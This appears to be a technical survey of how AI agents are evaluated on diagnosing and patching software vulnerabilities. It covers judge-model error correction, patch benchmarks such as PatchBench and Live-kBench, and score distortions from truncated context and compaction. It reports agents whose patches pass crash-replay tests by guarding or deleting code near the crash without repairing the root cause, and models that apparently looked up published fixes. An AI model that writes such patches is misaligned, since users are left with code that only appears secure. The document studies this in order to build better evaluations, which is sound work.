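Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 55% of an agent's answers. The share of answers that are actually correct is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7, or 50%. As a check, if 50 of 100 answers are correct, the judge accepts 45 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, for a total of 55.

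Errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity carry over into the corrected rate. If the specificity of 0.8 came from 50 wrong answers, of which the judge rejected 40, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from 39% to 56%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, the denominator is zero, and no correction is possible.

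A more serious problem arises when the judge's error rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents each explain 50% of vulnerabilities correctly, but the second writes more persuasively, so the judge rejects 80% of the first agent's wrong answers and only 60% of the second's. The judge passes 55% of the first agent's answers and 65% of the second's. If the evaluators correct both scores using a specificity of 0.8, they get 50% for the first agent and 64% for the second. The correction increases the gap between two equally accurate agents from 10 points to 14.

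Even if the judge treats every finding alike, it can wrongly credit one tool more often than another because some tools report more findings. In Liu and Böhme's experiment, LLM-Thinking reported an average of 7.7 findings per function and VulTrial reported 1.4. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of unmatched findings, LLM-Thinking would have about a 7% chance of getting credit for a vulnerability it had missed, and VulTrial about a 1% chance.

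Correcting the judge's errors for only one tool also makes a comparison unfair. Liu and Böhme examined the 11 vulnerabilities that CREED had apparently missed and found that two were grading errors by the judge. CREED therefore explained 41 of the 50 vulnerabilities, but they kept the published figure at 39. This was the right choice for the comparison because they had not checked the other tools' misses for the same error.

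The safest method is to have experts check a random sample of accepted and rejected answers from each agent. If they find that 45 of an agent's 55 accepted answers and 5 of its 45 rejected answers are correct, its true accuracy is 50 out of 100. This method doesn't assume that the judge treats all agents alike, but experts must check more answers as the number of agents grows.

Even a perfect correction only reproduces the score the experts would have given. If the developer fixed only the symptom, experts who rely on the same CVE description and patch as the judge may accept the same wrong explanation.

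## Grading the diagnosis by testing a patch

Evaluators can avoid grading a written diagnosis by asking the agent to repair the program. A correct repair is good evidence that the agent found the mistake, and a script can test it without a judge. Usually, the script applies the agent's patch to the vulnerable code, rebuilds the program and replays the proof-of-concept input. The agent passes if the program compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the error.

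Agents have become much better at stopping a crash. In *SEC-bench*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 200 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and the best agent repaired 34.0%. In 2026, Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on a version with 300 tasks, and it passed 97.3%. The two sets differ, but if the 300 tasks include the original 200, Codex passed at least 96% of those.

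It is less clear that agents have become as good at finding the cause. Codex may have recalled some fixes from memory, since 22% of its patches closely resembled the developer's. It changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches. In 92 of the tasks, the developer's fix was outside the stack, yet for 64% of these Codex changed a function on the stack and still passed. Lee and colleagues checked by hand that their own reference patches did not simply delete the vulnerable code, but the replay test would accept an agent's patch that did.

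### A guard in the wrong half of mruby

The mruby bug CVE-2022-1276 shows how a patch can pass testing without repairing the cause. The compiler and the virtual machine that runs its output share a convention for passing arguments to a function. Up to 14 arguments go into separate slots, while 15 or more go into an array in a single slot.

The crash occurs when a program assigns a value to part of a string using 13 positional arguments. A keyword argument and the assigned value bring the total to 15, so the compiler should pack them into an array. However, its condition starts packing at 14 positional arguments instead of 13, so it leaves them separate. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and expects an array, so it treats the first argument as the array's address and reads out of bounds.

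In Shen and colleagues' example, the developer patch corrects the condition in the compiler. An agent's patch instead makes the virtual machine check that the first argument is an array before unpacking it. The proof-of-concept input no longer crashes the program, so the agent's patch passes the replay test.

The compiler still packs the arguments wrongly. The agent guarded only one of the routines that read arguments, and a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. Also, if the first argument is an array, the new check succeeds, and the virtual machine uses that array's contents as the entire argument list. The program then continues with the wrong values, and the sanitizer reports nothing because every memory access is valid.

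### How PatchBench chooses and alters its bugs

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch patches like this one. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, all based on crashes in the ARVO collection. They kept only bugs where no function involved in the developer patch was on the crash stack, so an agent cannot find the place to repair by reading down the stack.

They also compared the crash stack with the call stack when the program first reached one of the repaired functions. The overlap is the number of functions on both stacks divided by the number on at least one, and it must be at most 1/2. If each stack has four functions and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, so the bug qualifies. A low overlap suggests that the mistake happened earlier in the run.

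Only about a third of the repair sites tested in RootSink were off the call stack, so an agent's PatchBench score probably understates how often it would repair a typical crash.

To make memorised fixes less useful, the researchers moved each bug into the newest version of the project that could still contain it. They reversed the developer patch to put the mistake back, then checked that the input crashed the program and that the developer patch stopped the crash. They also rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops and moving a condition into its own function, so the old patch no longer fits.

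Finally, they examined every developer patch by hand, removed unrelated changes and discarded bugs whose patch did not repair the cause. One discarded bug was in Skia, a graphics library. The commit that ARVO lists as the fix deletes a macro, which changes the width of a value in the fuzzer's input format. The program then reads the old crashing input differently and no longer crashes, but the buffer overflow is still there. ARVO's check, which replays the input before and after the commit, had accepted the fix.

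### Testing more than one input

A single input exercises one route to a bug, so PatchBench generates more inputs. For each task, Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each. VulnLoc's fuzzer, which stays close to the original crash, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug. The other fuzzer, which explored the program more widely, found a median of four.

The researchers ran every generated input on both the vulnerable program and the program with the reference patch. Inputs that caused the reported crash only in the vulnerable version form the crashing set, and inputs that caused no sanitizer error in either form the benign set. An agent's patch has to pass two groups of checks:

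- **Security:** no input in the crashing set may cause a sanitizer error. The program may reject the input or process it safely.
- **Semantics:** benign inputs must cause no sanitizer error and must produce the same output as the reference version. The program must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

The comparison uses the reference version because a correct repair sometimes changes the output. The vulnerable mruby, for instance, mishandles some arguments even when it doesn't crash, and an agent shouldn't have to preserve that behaviour.

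A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both groups. The table shows six of the 11 agents that Shen and colleagues tested. Atlantis is a leading entry in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities by themselves. It had a budget of up to $20 per task, and the other agents had $5.

| Agent | Original input | Security | Semantics | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
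| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Codex stopped the original crash in 207 of 213 tasks and solved 126. Another 48 of its patches prevented crashes on every crashing input but failed on benign inputs or unit tests. Across the 11 agents, the replay test overstated the share of tasks solved by a factor of 1.83 (83.1% versus 45.3%). It also changed the agents' ranking. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

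The semantics column means little by itself, because a program that still has the bug can behave normally on ordinary inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches, for example, passed the semantics checks more often than they stopped the crash.

All 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. A higher spending limit would probably not have helped much. When Shen and colleagues raised the limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex improved from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no further gain after $15.

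### Why the patches failed

Among patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check, the most common failure was a guard near the crash. It accounts for 41 of the 81 such patches from Codex, and about half of those from Claude Code and from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a bug from RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the program wrote past its end. With other inputs, the same bad values reached different arrays and the program crashed there.

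Other patches stopped an overflow but changed what the program did. In Assimp, a library for 3D models, a loop skipped a face without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which changed the number of faces the function returned. Buttercup, another competition entry, repaired an overflow in the network library nDPI by deleting the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. Some agents also added conditions so broad that the program rejected valid input.

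A strict comparison of outputs could also reject a sound repair that behaves slightly differently. To check this, Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison, and none repaired the vulnerability. But they also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place. Counting those as failures would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

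An earlier benchmark, AutoPatchBench, gives a more pessimistic picture of how much fuzzing can catch. Meta released it in April 2025 with 136 crashes from ARVO, and tested a simple patch generator on 113 of them, chosen because the cause lies within one function. With each model tested, roughly 60% of the crashes got a patch that passed the replay test, but only 5% to 11% got one that also survived ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the correctly repaired program. These percentages are weak evidence about current agents, because the models are now old and the generator could change only functions on the crash stack.

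Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed replay and fuzzing, and they rejected 39. The automated comparison with the repaired program rejected 32 of those 39 but passed the other seven. It also passed all five good patches, so seven of the 12 patches that passed every automated check were wrong. Five good patches are too few to show that the comparison rarely rejects a correct one. AutoPatchBench compares the values of variables inside the program, but two correct repairs can compute the same result in different ways, so PatchBench compares the final output instead.

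### Crashes in the Linux kernel

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Linux kernel bugs. Their benchmark, Live-kBench, collects new crashes from syzbot every week and keeps those it can reproduce. The first release has 534 bugs reported between April 2024 and December 2025. Each has a date, so evaluators can separate bugs fixed before a model's training cutoff from those fixed later.

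Kernel crashes often depend on timing, so a kernel with a faulty patch may survive one replay by luck. The researchers therefore ran the crashing program 25 times on each patched kernel. The last five runs still exposed 51 more failures among 5,340 patches.

Huang and colleagues also asked a judge model whether each patch was equivalent to the developer's. Two patches count as equivalent only if they have the same structure and logic, apart from small differences such as variable names. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74.2% of the crashes, but only 19.9% of its patches both stopped the crash and matched the developer's. Huang and colleagues treat these figures as upper and lower limits on the share of valid patches, since a valid repair can differ from the developer's. That range is very wide, and PatchBench's direct tests are better evidence of how often a passing patch is wrong.

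The judge agreed fairly well with humans, matching their verdicts on 71 of 79 patches (90%) from an earlier study. A judge that called every patch different would have matched 54, but agreement was still well above chance (Cohen's kappa is about 0.76). The 90% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose this judge for doing best of four models on the same 79 patches.

Gemini 3 Pro's training data ends at the end of January 2025. On the 218 bugs fixed by then, 16.7% of its patches matched the developer's, compared with 13.6% on the 316 bugs fixed later. Huang and colleagues report this as a 23% advantage, which is the relative difference. The absolute difference is three percentage points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

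They describe three kinds of patch that stop the crash without a proper repair:

- **Amputation or early return:** the program skips the code that would have failed.
- **Silent error:** the patch replaces a bad value with a valid one when the function should have returned an error.
- **Incoherent hotfix:** the patch stops the crash but leaves other data or the error handling inconsistent.

A patch can also fail the replay test even though it fixed the bug. In some of the 52 cases that Gemini 3 Pro never solved in ten attempts, the patch stopped the original crash, but the same input then triggered a different, older bug.

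Huang and colleagues also tested agents that could run the replay test while they worked. Gemini 3 Pro stopped 75.0% of crashes with this feedback and 58.1% without it. The share of patches equivalent to the developer's hardly changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%, and neither did the overlap between the files that the agent and the developer edited. Some of the extra successes may be valid repairs of a different kind. But if the feedback had helped the agent find root causes, the overlap in files should have grown. More likely, the feedback mostly helped the agent find some change that stops the crash.

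### Does a better diagnosis lead to a better patch?

If patches are good evidence of diagnosis, an agent that knows more about the cause should write better ones. Huang and colleagues tested a weak form of this prediction by telling Gemini 3 Pro which files the developer had changed. With this hint, the agent stopped fewer crashes (69.4% instead of 75.0%), but more of its patches were equivalent to the developer's (17.2% instead of 15.3%). An evaluator who used only the replay test would conclude that the hint had made the agent worse.

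In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet varied the information in the prompts more directly. They chose six vulnerabilities that were disclosed between March and May 2026 and needed complicated repairs, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Chrome. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability from prompts that gave correct, incomplete or wrong information. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model seemed to have looked for the published fix.

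In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining patches closed the vulnerability cleanly, and 20.1% closed it but changed unrelated behaviour. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both. The share of clean repairs was 31% with correct information about the vulnerability and the fix, and 15% with wrong information about the root cause or the fix.

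The right diagnosis roughly doubled the chance of a clean repair compared with a wrong one, but more than two-thirds of the patches were still defective. These percentages may not hold for other software, because the thousands of patches covered only six vulnerabilities and the success rate varied greatly between them. The two models that wrote the patches also graded them, each grading its own work and the other's. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the two grades and passed disagreements to people.

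Even patches that closed the vulnerability were often fragile. 1Password reports that more than a third of these patches blocked a route to the dangerous operation but left the operation in place. In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions as code. Both models often patched this by escaping certain characters in the input. A proper repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one, so that a different malicious string cannot get through.

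### Kumushi

Wang and colleagues built an agent, Kumushi, that receives help with finding the cause before it starts on the patch. A fuzzer first spends up to 12 hours turning the crashing input into others that also crash the program. Kumushi records which functions run each time and adds functions from the crash stack and from an analysis of how data moves through the code. It scores each function by combining the different kinds of evidence:

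s = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores from each kind of evidence. In one example, a function scores 0.85 because it is on the crash stack and 0.95 because it helped allocate and free the memory involved. Its combined score is 1 − 0.15 × 0.05, or 0.9925. A function with only one kind of evidence cannot score that high. The 20 highest-scoring functions go to a language model, which writes the patch.

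Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with Codex on 178 bugs, using GPT-5.2 for both. They checked the patches automatically by replaying the input, running the project's tests, and fuzzing the patched program for 12 hours. Three reviewers from a pool of eight graduate students with experience in software security then assessed each patch that had passed, without knowing which tool had written it.

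| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all automated checks | 153 of 178 (86.0%) | 152 of 178 (85.4%) |
| Repaired the root cause, of those that passed | 119 (77.8%) | 129 (84.9%) |
| Repaired only a symptom, of those that passed | 34 (22.2%) | 23 (15.1%) |
| Preferred, of 144 bugs that both tools patched | 39 | 68 |
| Average cost per bug | $0.86 | $4.02 |

The automated checks could not distinguish between the two tools, and of the 305 patches that passed, 57 repaired only a symptom. These checks were much stricter than a single replay, so this is strong evidence that passing a single replay does not establish that a patch repairs the root cause.

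The evidence that Kumushi diagnoses better is weaker. The raters preferred its patches significantly more often (p = 0.0065), but they chose the more precise patch when both repaired the cause, so some of these preferences don't reflect better diagnosis. The difference in root-cause repairs, 84.9% against 77.8%, could be due to chance. The raters agreed moderately on what counts as a root-cause repair, with a kappa of about 0.6 for each tool.

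Kumushi also received written guidelines for good fixes, which Codex did not, and it used almost five times as many tokens. The comparison therefore can't show how much of its advantage came from the list of functions. An ablation, which removes one component and keeps the rest, could measure that. A simple version would be to give Codex the same guidelines without the list.

In another mruby bug, the extra information did not help. The compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after it had calculated a jump's target, so the virtual machine jumped into the middle of an instruction and read past the end of a table. Kumushi's evidence did not lead back to the compiler, and Kumushi guarded the read instead. Codex wrote a tool to display the compiled instructions, saw that the jump was one byte off, and fixed the compiler.

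### Right diagnosis, wrong patch

An agent can understand a bug and still write a bad patch. One of the bugs in Wang and colleagues' study is in libsndfile, an audio library that decodes sound in blocks. The decoder assumes that the data in each block divides evenly among the channels, but the code that reads the file header never checks this. Codex explicitly stated the missing check. It then read more of the surrounding code, dropped the most important part of the check and put guards around the writes in the decoding loop. The raters classed the patch as a symptom fix, although a grader reading Codex's reasoning would give it credit for the diagnosis.

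An older tool, PatchAgent, often failed in a similar way. Wang and colleagues studied 24 bugs that it failed to repair in ten attempts each. In nine, it never examined the code the developer had repaired. In another nine, it looked at the right line but edited something else, and in the remaining six it stayed on the right line but could not write a patch that compiled and stopped the crash. Looking at the right line doesn't prove that it understood the mistake, but a failed patch was poor evidence that it had searched in the wrong place. Some failures have even less to do with diagnosis. In 23.5% of PatchBench tasks, Buttercup produced no patch because its search component could not find the relevant code.

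A patch can also pass the tests when the diagnosis behind it is wrong, as happened with a bug in the XML library libxml2. When the parser runs out of buffer space, it stops and points its cursor at an empty string. Another function then moves the cursor back by one, to before the start of the string, and a third function reads from there. Codex never looked at the function that resets the cursor. It blamed the parser's handling of the end of the file and added guards that work only once the parser has marked the input as finished. Kumushi limited how far back the cursor could move. Both patches passed all the automated checks, and both changed the same line, so scoring them by location would not have distinguished them either.

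Evaluators who want to measure diagnosis can ask the agent for a short explanation before it starts on the patch, and grade the two separately. For libsndfile, Codex's explanation would then pass and its patch would fail. For libxml2, its explanation would fail even though its patch survived 12 hours of fuzzing.

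## What is lost when code is cut to fit the context window

An agent that never receives the faulty length check in pjsip can only guess that the check is wrong. The check can be missing because the code is too long for the model's context window, or because the software around the model shortens the text before the model sees it. Text can be lost in four places, and each loss affects the score differently.

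| Where text is lost | Example of what goes missing | What the score then partly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code given to the model | The end of a long function | Whether the mistake happens to come before the cut |
| Output returned by a tool | The last entries of a search result | How well the agent recovers what the scaffold dropped |
| The agent's summary of its earlier work | A suspicion it had not yet checked | How well the model takes notes |
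| Material given to a judge | The last files of the developer patch | Whether the judge could see what the answer should match |

### Functions longer than the window

Many models trained to detect vulnerable functions, such as CodeBERT, can read only 512 tokens. Researchers usually keep the beginning of a longer function and drop the rest. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) covers this and eight other problems in a review of 72 papers on language models and security, published at leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It reports truncation throughout 14 papers and in part of another four, and lists it as likely in six more. Only ten of these 24 papers, a third of the total, discussed the problem. The count is approximate because the study's reviewers often disagreed about truncation at first (Fleiss' kappa 0.39) and settled their differences by discussion.

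Evertz and colleagues also counted the tokens in functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets:

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

The review reports that 49.3% of the functions overall are longer than 512 tokens and 29.1% are longer than 1,024. Pooling the counts behind its table gives similar shares, 50.5% and 29.6%. Eight of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers in the review used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer, so about half of such functions would not fit in those models' input.

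However, a function can exceed the limit without losing the faulty line. Cutting a 600-token function at 512 tokens removes the last 88. If the mistake is equally likely to be anywhere in the function, the chance of losing it is 88/600, or about 15%. For a 2,048-token function, the chance is 75%. Evertz and colleagues give the example of CVE-2014-2669 in the database PostgreSQL. The vulnerable function multiplies a count by the size of a data structure, and on 32-bit systems the result can overflow and make the program reserve too little memory. The multiplication starts at token 692, so a 512-token cut removes it and a 1,024-token cut keeps it.

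Evertz and colleagues call their percentages a lower bound on the problem, because a model may also need code from outside the function. That is reasonable as a measure of how often a model lacks something it needs, but the percentages are an upper bound on how often truncation removed the faulty line itself.

### Identical inputs with opposite labels

Truncation can also make a test question impossible to answer. Many datasets pair a vulnerable function with its repaired version. If the developer changed only lines beyond the cut, the model receives the same text twice, once labelled vulnerable and once labelled safe. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Linux kernel, where the two versions of a function with a memory leak are identical after a cut at 512 tokens. It reports the same problem in 1,473 of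 5,480 PrimeVul pairs (27%).

This puts a ceiling on accuracy. A model that gives the same answer to the same text gets exactly one function right in each identical pair. If a share t of the pairs is identical and the model answers every other pair perfectly, its accuracy is:

maximum accuracy = (1 − t) × 1 + t × 1/2 = 1 − t/2

If cutting the code makes the two functions identical in 30% of pairs, a model's accuracy can be at most 85%. In 100 pairs, it can get all 140 functions right in the 70 pairs that still differ, but only 30 of the 60 functions in the identical pairs, for a total of 170 out of 200. In PrimeVul, where 27% of pairs are identical, the maximum is about 87%. Guessing at random does not help, because the model would still get an average of one function right in each identical pair.

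The ceiling is lower if a model gets credit only for judging both versions correctly. A model that gives the same answer whenever it sees the same code then fails every pair that the cut makes identical, so it cannot score above 73% on PrimeVul. The real limits may be lower still, because the cut can remove the repair and leave two versions that differ only in a renamed variable.

Identical pairs also cause problems in training because they give the model contradictory examples. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by slicing, which keeps the lines most likely to matter instead of the first 512 tokens. Their program starts with function calls, array and pointer accesses, and arithmetic, then adds the lines that influence these or depend on them until it reaches the limit. Models trained on sliced functions did 4% better on average. But Li and colleagues also sliced the test functions, so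 some of the improvement may come from the test having fewer impossible questions.

### Large windows and faults near the end of a file

Current models can read hundreds of thousands of tokens. A single function rarely exceeds that window, but a repository often does, so a person or a program still has to choose what the model reads. At about four characters per token, the 10-megabyte repositories in VLoc Bench contain roughly 2.5 million tokens, over six times the 400,000-token window of GPT-5 Mini.

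Having room for the code also doesn't ensure a correct answer. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini on functions from commits made after its training cutoff, and it did worse than most of the older models they had fine-tuned for the task, including ones limited to 512 tokens. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference, since GPT-5 Mini had no training specific to the task.

Models can also overlook code that is in the window. In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025), Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 794 files that each contained one of three common web vulnerabilities, and asked for the faulty line. The models found fewer vulnerabilities in longer files and fewer when the vulnerability came later in the file. Because longer files might contain harder bugs, the researchers also ran a controlled test in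 which they placed the faulty code from 15 vulnerabilities at different positions in files of 4,000 to 25,000 characters, filling the rest with other code from the same file or repository.

The models still did worse when the same code came later in the file. At the two larger file sizes, their wrong answers clustered near the top. Even the largest files used only about 5% of GPT-4o's window, so truncation cannot explain the result. Sovrano and colleagues call the pattern "lost in the end". They suspect that the models had learned to look near the top because real vulnerabilities are often found there, but they did not test this.

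The obvious remedy is chunking, or splitting a file into pieces and asking the model about each one separately. Sovrano and colleagues tried pieces of 500 to 6,500 characters and reported an average relative increase in recall of over 37%. GPT-4o's recall for path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, rose from 0.571 to 0.666, and GPT-3.5's recall for cross-site scripting rose from 0.192 to 0.376.

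The improvement probably overstates how much better the models read short pieces. Sovrano and colleagues chose the best chunk size for each model and type of vulnerability using the same files they report results on. Chunking also gives the model more guesses, because it can name a line in each piece. A file of 6,255 characters, the median for SQL injection, makes about 13 pieces of 500 characters.

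Chunking also creates false alarms by removing context. If a program inserts a user's name into a database query, a model that sees only that line will reasonably report an SQL injection, even if the program made the name safe earlier in the file. This is a serious drawback for root-cause analysis, because the check and the operation it should protect are often far apart. In pjsip, a small chunk could contain only the copy or only the length check.

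All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and the study covers only three types of vulnerability, so the size of the effect may be quite different today. The finding is still a good reason to test for position effects, which requires little more than moving a function within a file.

### Shortened tool output

Agents usually search a repository, open parts of files and run programs rather than read all the code, and the scaffold controls how much of each result reaches the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) measured what was lost in an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of Linux kernel activity. The researchers introduced the faults themselves. The faults were not vulnerabilities, but the agent had to work back from symptoms to a cause, much as it would for a vulnerability.

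Over 720 runs, the scaffold shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results (34%). The longest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window, so there was plenty of room for the missing text. The scaffold kept only the beginning of each long result, and the results always listed their fields in the same order, so it kept cutting the same fields. In the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of 742 calls and another in 4.7%.

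The first list contained the evidence for faults that started a new process, and the second contained the evidence for faults in containers (isolated groups of processes) that were already running. In each of two test applications, the agent correctly diagnosed between 40 and 55 of 60 new-process faults, but at most 24 of 60 running-container faults. From these scores alone, an evaluator might conclude that the model was bad at diagnosing faults in running containers.

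The cut may not be the main cause of that difference, though. Sehgal and colleagues repaired the scaffold and then reintroduced the cut by itself. The agent named the right process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it. It did more work with the cut, as the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68 and the number of computations from 18 to 32. The researchers then reversed the order of the fields, so that the cut always removed the list naming the faulty process. They expected the agent to fail, but it again got all 15 right, with 76 calls. The faulty process was the busiest in the recording, so it also appeared at the top of other tables.

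An agent can therefore often work around a cut if the evidence is available elsewhere. In a larger recording from a real deployment, the faulty service did not stand out, and the cut removed all 128 records in the relevant list. The agent was right in three of six runs without the cut and in none of five with it. The missing records may explain the difference, but with so few runs it could easily be chance (p = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test).

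In the controlled runs, the cut added 15 calls to the median run, which is as many commands as VLoc Bench allows for a whole task. Under that limit, an agent could fail because it had used up its commands looking for text that the scaffold had removed.

Sehgal and colleagues also examined seven agent frameworks and found two that cut tool output by position. One keeps the first 500 characters, and the other removes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Keeping only the beginning is especially bad for some crash reports. When a program uses memory after freeing it, AddressSanitizer first lists the functions active at the bad access, then those that freed and allocated the memory. The agent would see where the bad access happened but lose the parts of the report most likely to help it find the mistake.

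Cuts are much rarer in coding agents with more generous limits. *TurnCost* (2026) counts 518 cuts in 56,164 tool results (0.92%) and notes that SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, allows 100,000 characters by default. However, the cuts were spread over 367 of 600 runs, so 61% of runs lost some text. An evaluator who reports only the share of shortened results could make the problem look negligible.

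Telling the agent about a cut also helps. According to *TurnCost*, agents narrowed their search in 76.9% of cases where the scaffold suggested doing so, compared with 44.0% where it only marked the cut. The second group had only 50 cases, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Saving the full output to a file preserves it, but the agent then has to find the relevant part. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tests this with a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Agents that read the reports from files computed the correct value about as often as agents that received the text directly, but gave it as their answer less often. An agent diagnosing a vulnerability might likewise print the decisive value in a debugger and then base its explanation on something else.

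### Summaries of earlier work

A long investigation can fill even a large window. Many scaffolds then use compaction, in which a model replaces the history of the run with a summary and the agent continues from that. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents can still finish their work afterwards. It uses 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The tasks were searching for information, fixing ordinary software bugs, and doing office work with files and tools. The benchmark stops a successful run partway through, has a model shorten the history to about 10% of its length, and lets the agent continue from the same point.

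The agent completed an average of 56.7% of the tasks with summaries from 12 models, and 68.5% with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote. Some failures were not caused by the summary, because the agent received only as many further steps as the original run had needed, and a second attempt can take longer by chance. A reduction to 10% is also severe, and the coding runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, so no real agent would have needed to shorten them.

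The results depend heavily on where the agent's progress is stored:

| Share of the run completed before compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, with neither history nor summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In a coding task, the agent's edits remain in the repository, so it can often continue even if it remembers nothing. In a search, most of the progress is in the text that compaction replaces with a summary, so compaction does more damage the later it happens. Root-cause analysis is probably closer to search. An agent that has read twenty functions and ruled out nineteen leaves no trace of this in the code unless it writes notes or adds debugging statements. Compaction may therefore hurt agents less on tests that ask for a patch than on tests that ask for an explanation.

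A bad summary can omit something or get it wrong. Suppose an agent suspects the length check in pjsip but has not yet determined whether the remaining length includes the header. If the summary omits the suspicion, the agent has to find the check again. If the summary records the check as correct, the agent will probably look elsewhere and give a wrong diagnosis. Chen and colleagues found signs of both problems in the failed runs. Agents repeated finished work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary omitted something critical. Summaries that presented a tentative idea as settled were more common in runs that failed early (56.7%) than in runs that used up their steps (46.0%).

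Some loss is unavoidable. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary. If a later question depends on the difference between them, the agent cannot answer it from the summary alone. The truncated function pairs have the same problem, except that an agent can usually go back and read the code again. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) argues that the loss becomes a problem when the agent has to recover the information within a limited number of steps, which fits the extra tool calls in Sehgal and colleagues' experiment.

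Compaction can also help, since old search results and abandoned theories may distract the model. *AutoCompact* (2026) describes coding agents trained to choose when to summarise, instead of doing so whenever the window is nearly full. They solved more tasks on two software-repair benchmarks, and compaction was especially useful when the budget was tight. A run with compaction would therefore not necessarily have gone better without it. *AutoCompact* also warns that a summary triggered only by length can interrupt a step while the agent still needs the evidence. In a diagnosis, that could happen after the agent has traced a bad value to one function but before it has checked the caller.

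### Cut material for a judge

A judge model also has a context window, and the explanations, patches and logs it reads can be long. Nobody seems to have measured how often judges receive shortened material or how many verdicts this changes, but some likely errors are easy to predict.

Cutting the explanation may remove its conclusion, which many agents put last. This would penalise agents that write more more often, even if their diagnoses were equally good. Cutting the patch may remove the change that fixes the mistake. Git normally lists changed files alphabetically, so a fixed limit would tend to remove files whose names come late in the alphabet, regardless of their importance. The judge might then reject a correct explanation because nothing in the remaining patch supports it, or accept a wrong one that happens to fit an unrelated change.

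Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct explanations when given the whole patch and 50% when the important change is missing. If the change is missing in a fifth of the tasks, the judge accepts 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%, of correct explanations. Experts who estimate the judge's errors from a sample of short patches would not notice the drop from 90%.

### Checks an evaluator can run

The simplest precaution is to log every cut. For each piece of text, the log should record the original length, the length that reached the model and which part is missing. The scaffold has to save the full text before shortening it. Sehgal and colleagues point out that an ordinary run log contains only what the tool delivered, so researchers can't use it to tell what was lost. The same applies to summaries and judge prompts. Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report the window size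 and the share of inputs that exceed it, and suggest checking how performance changes with input length.

The next check is whether the model's input still contained the root cause. If the reference answer is a line of code, a program can search the input for it. In pjsip, it would look for the comparison of `pdu_len` with `attr_val_len`. If the mistake is missing code, the program can look for the lines on either side of where the code should have been. For pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, it should also count the pairs whose shortened versions are identical. In an agent's run, it also matters when the line appeared. An agent that never opened the right file failed at searching, but one that requested the file and received only the first half may have done nothing wrong.

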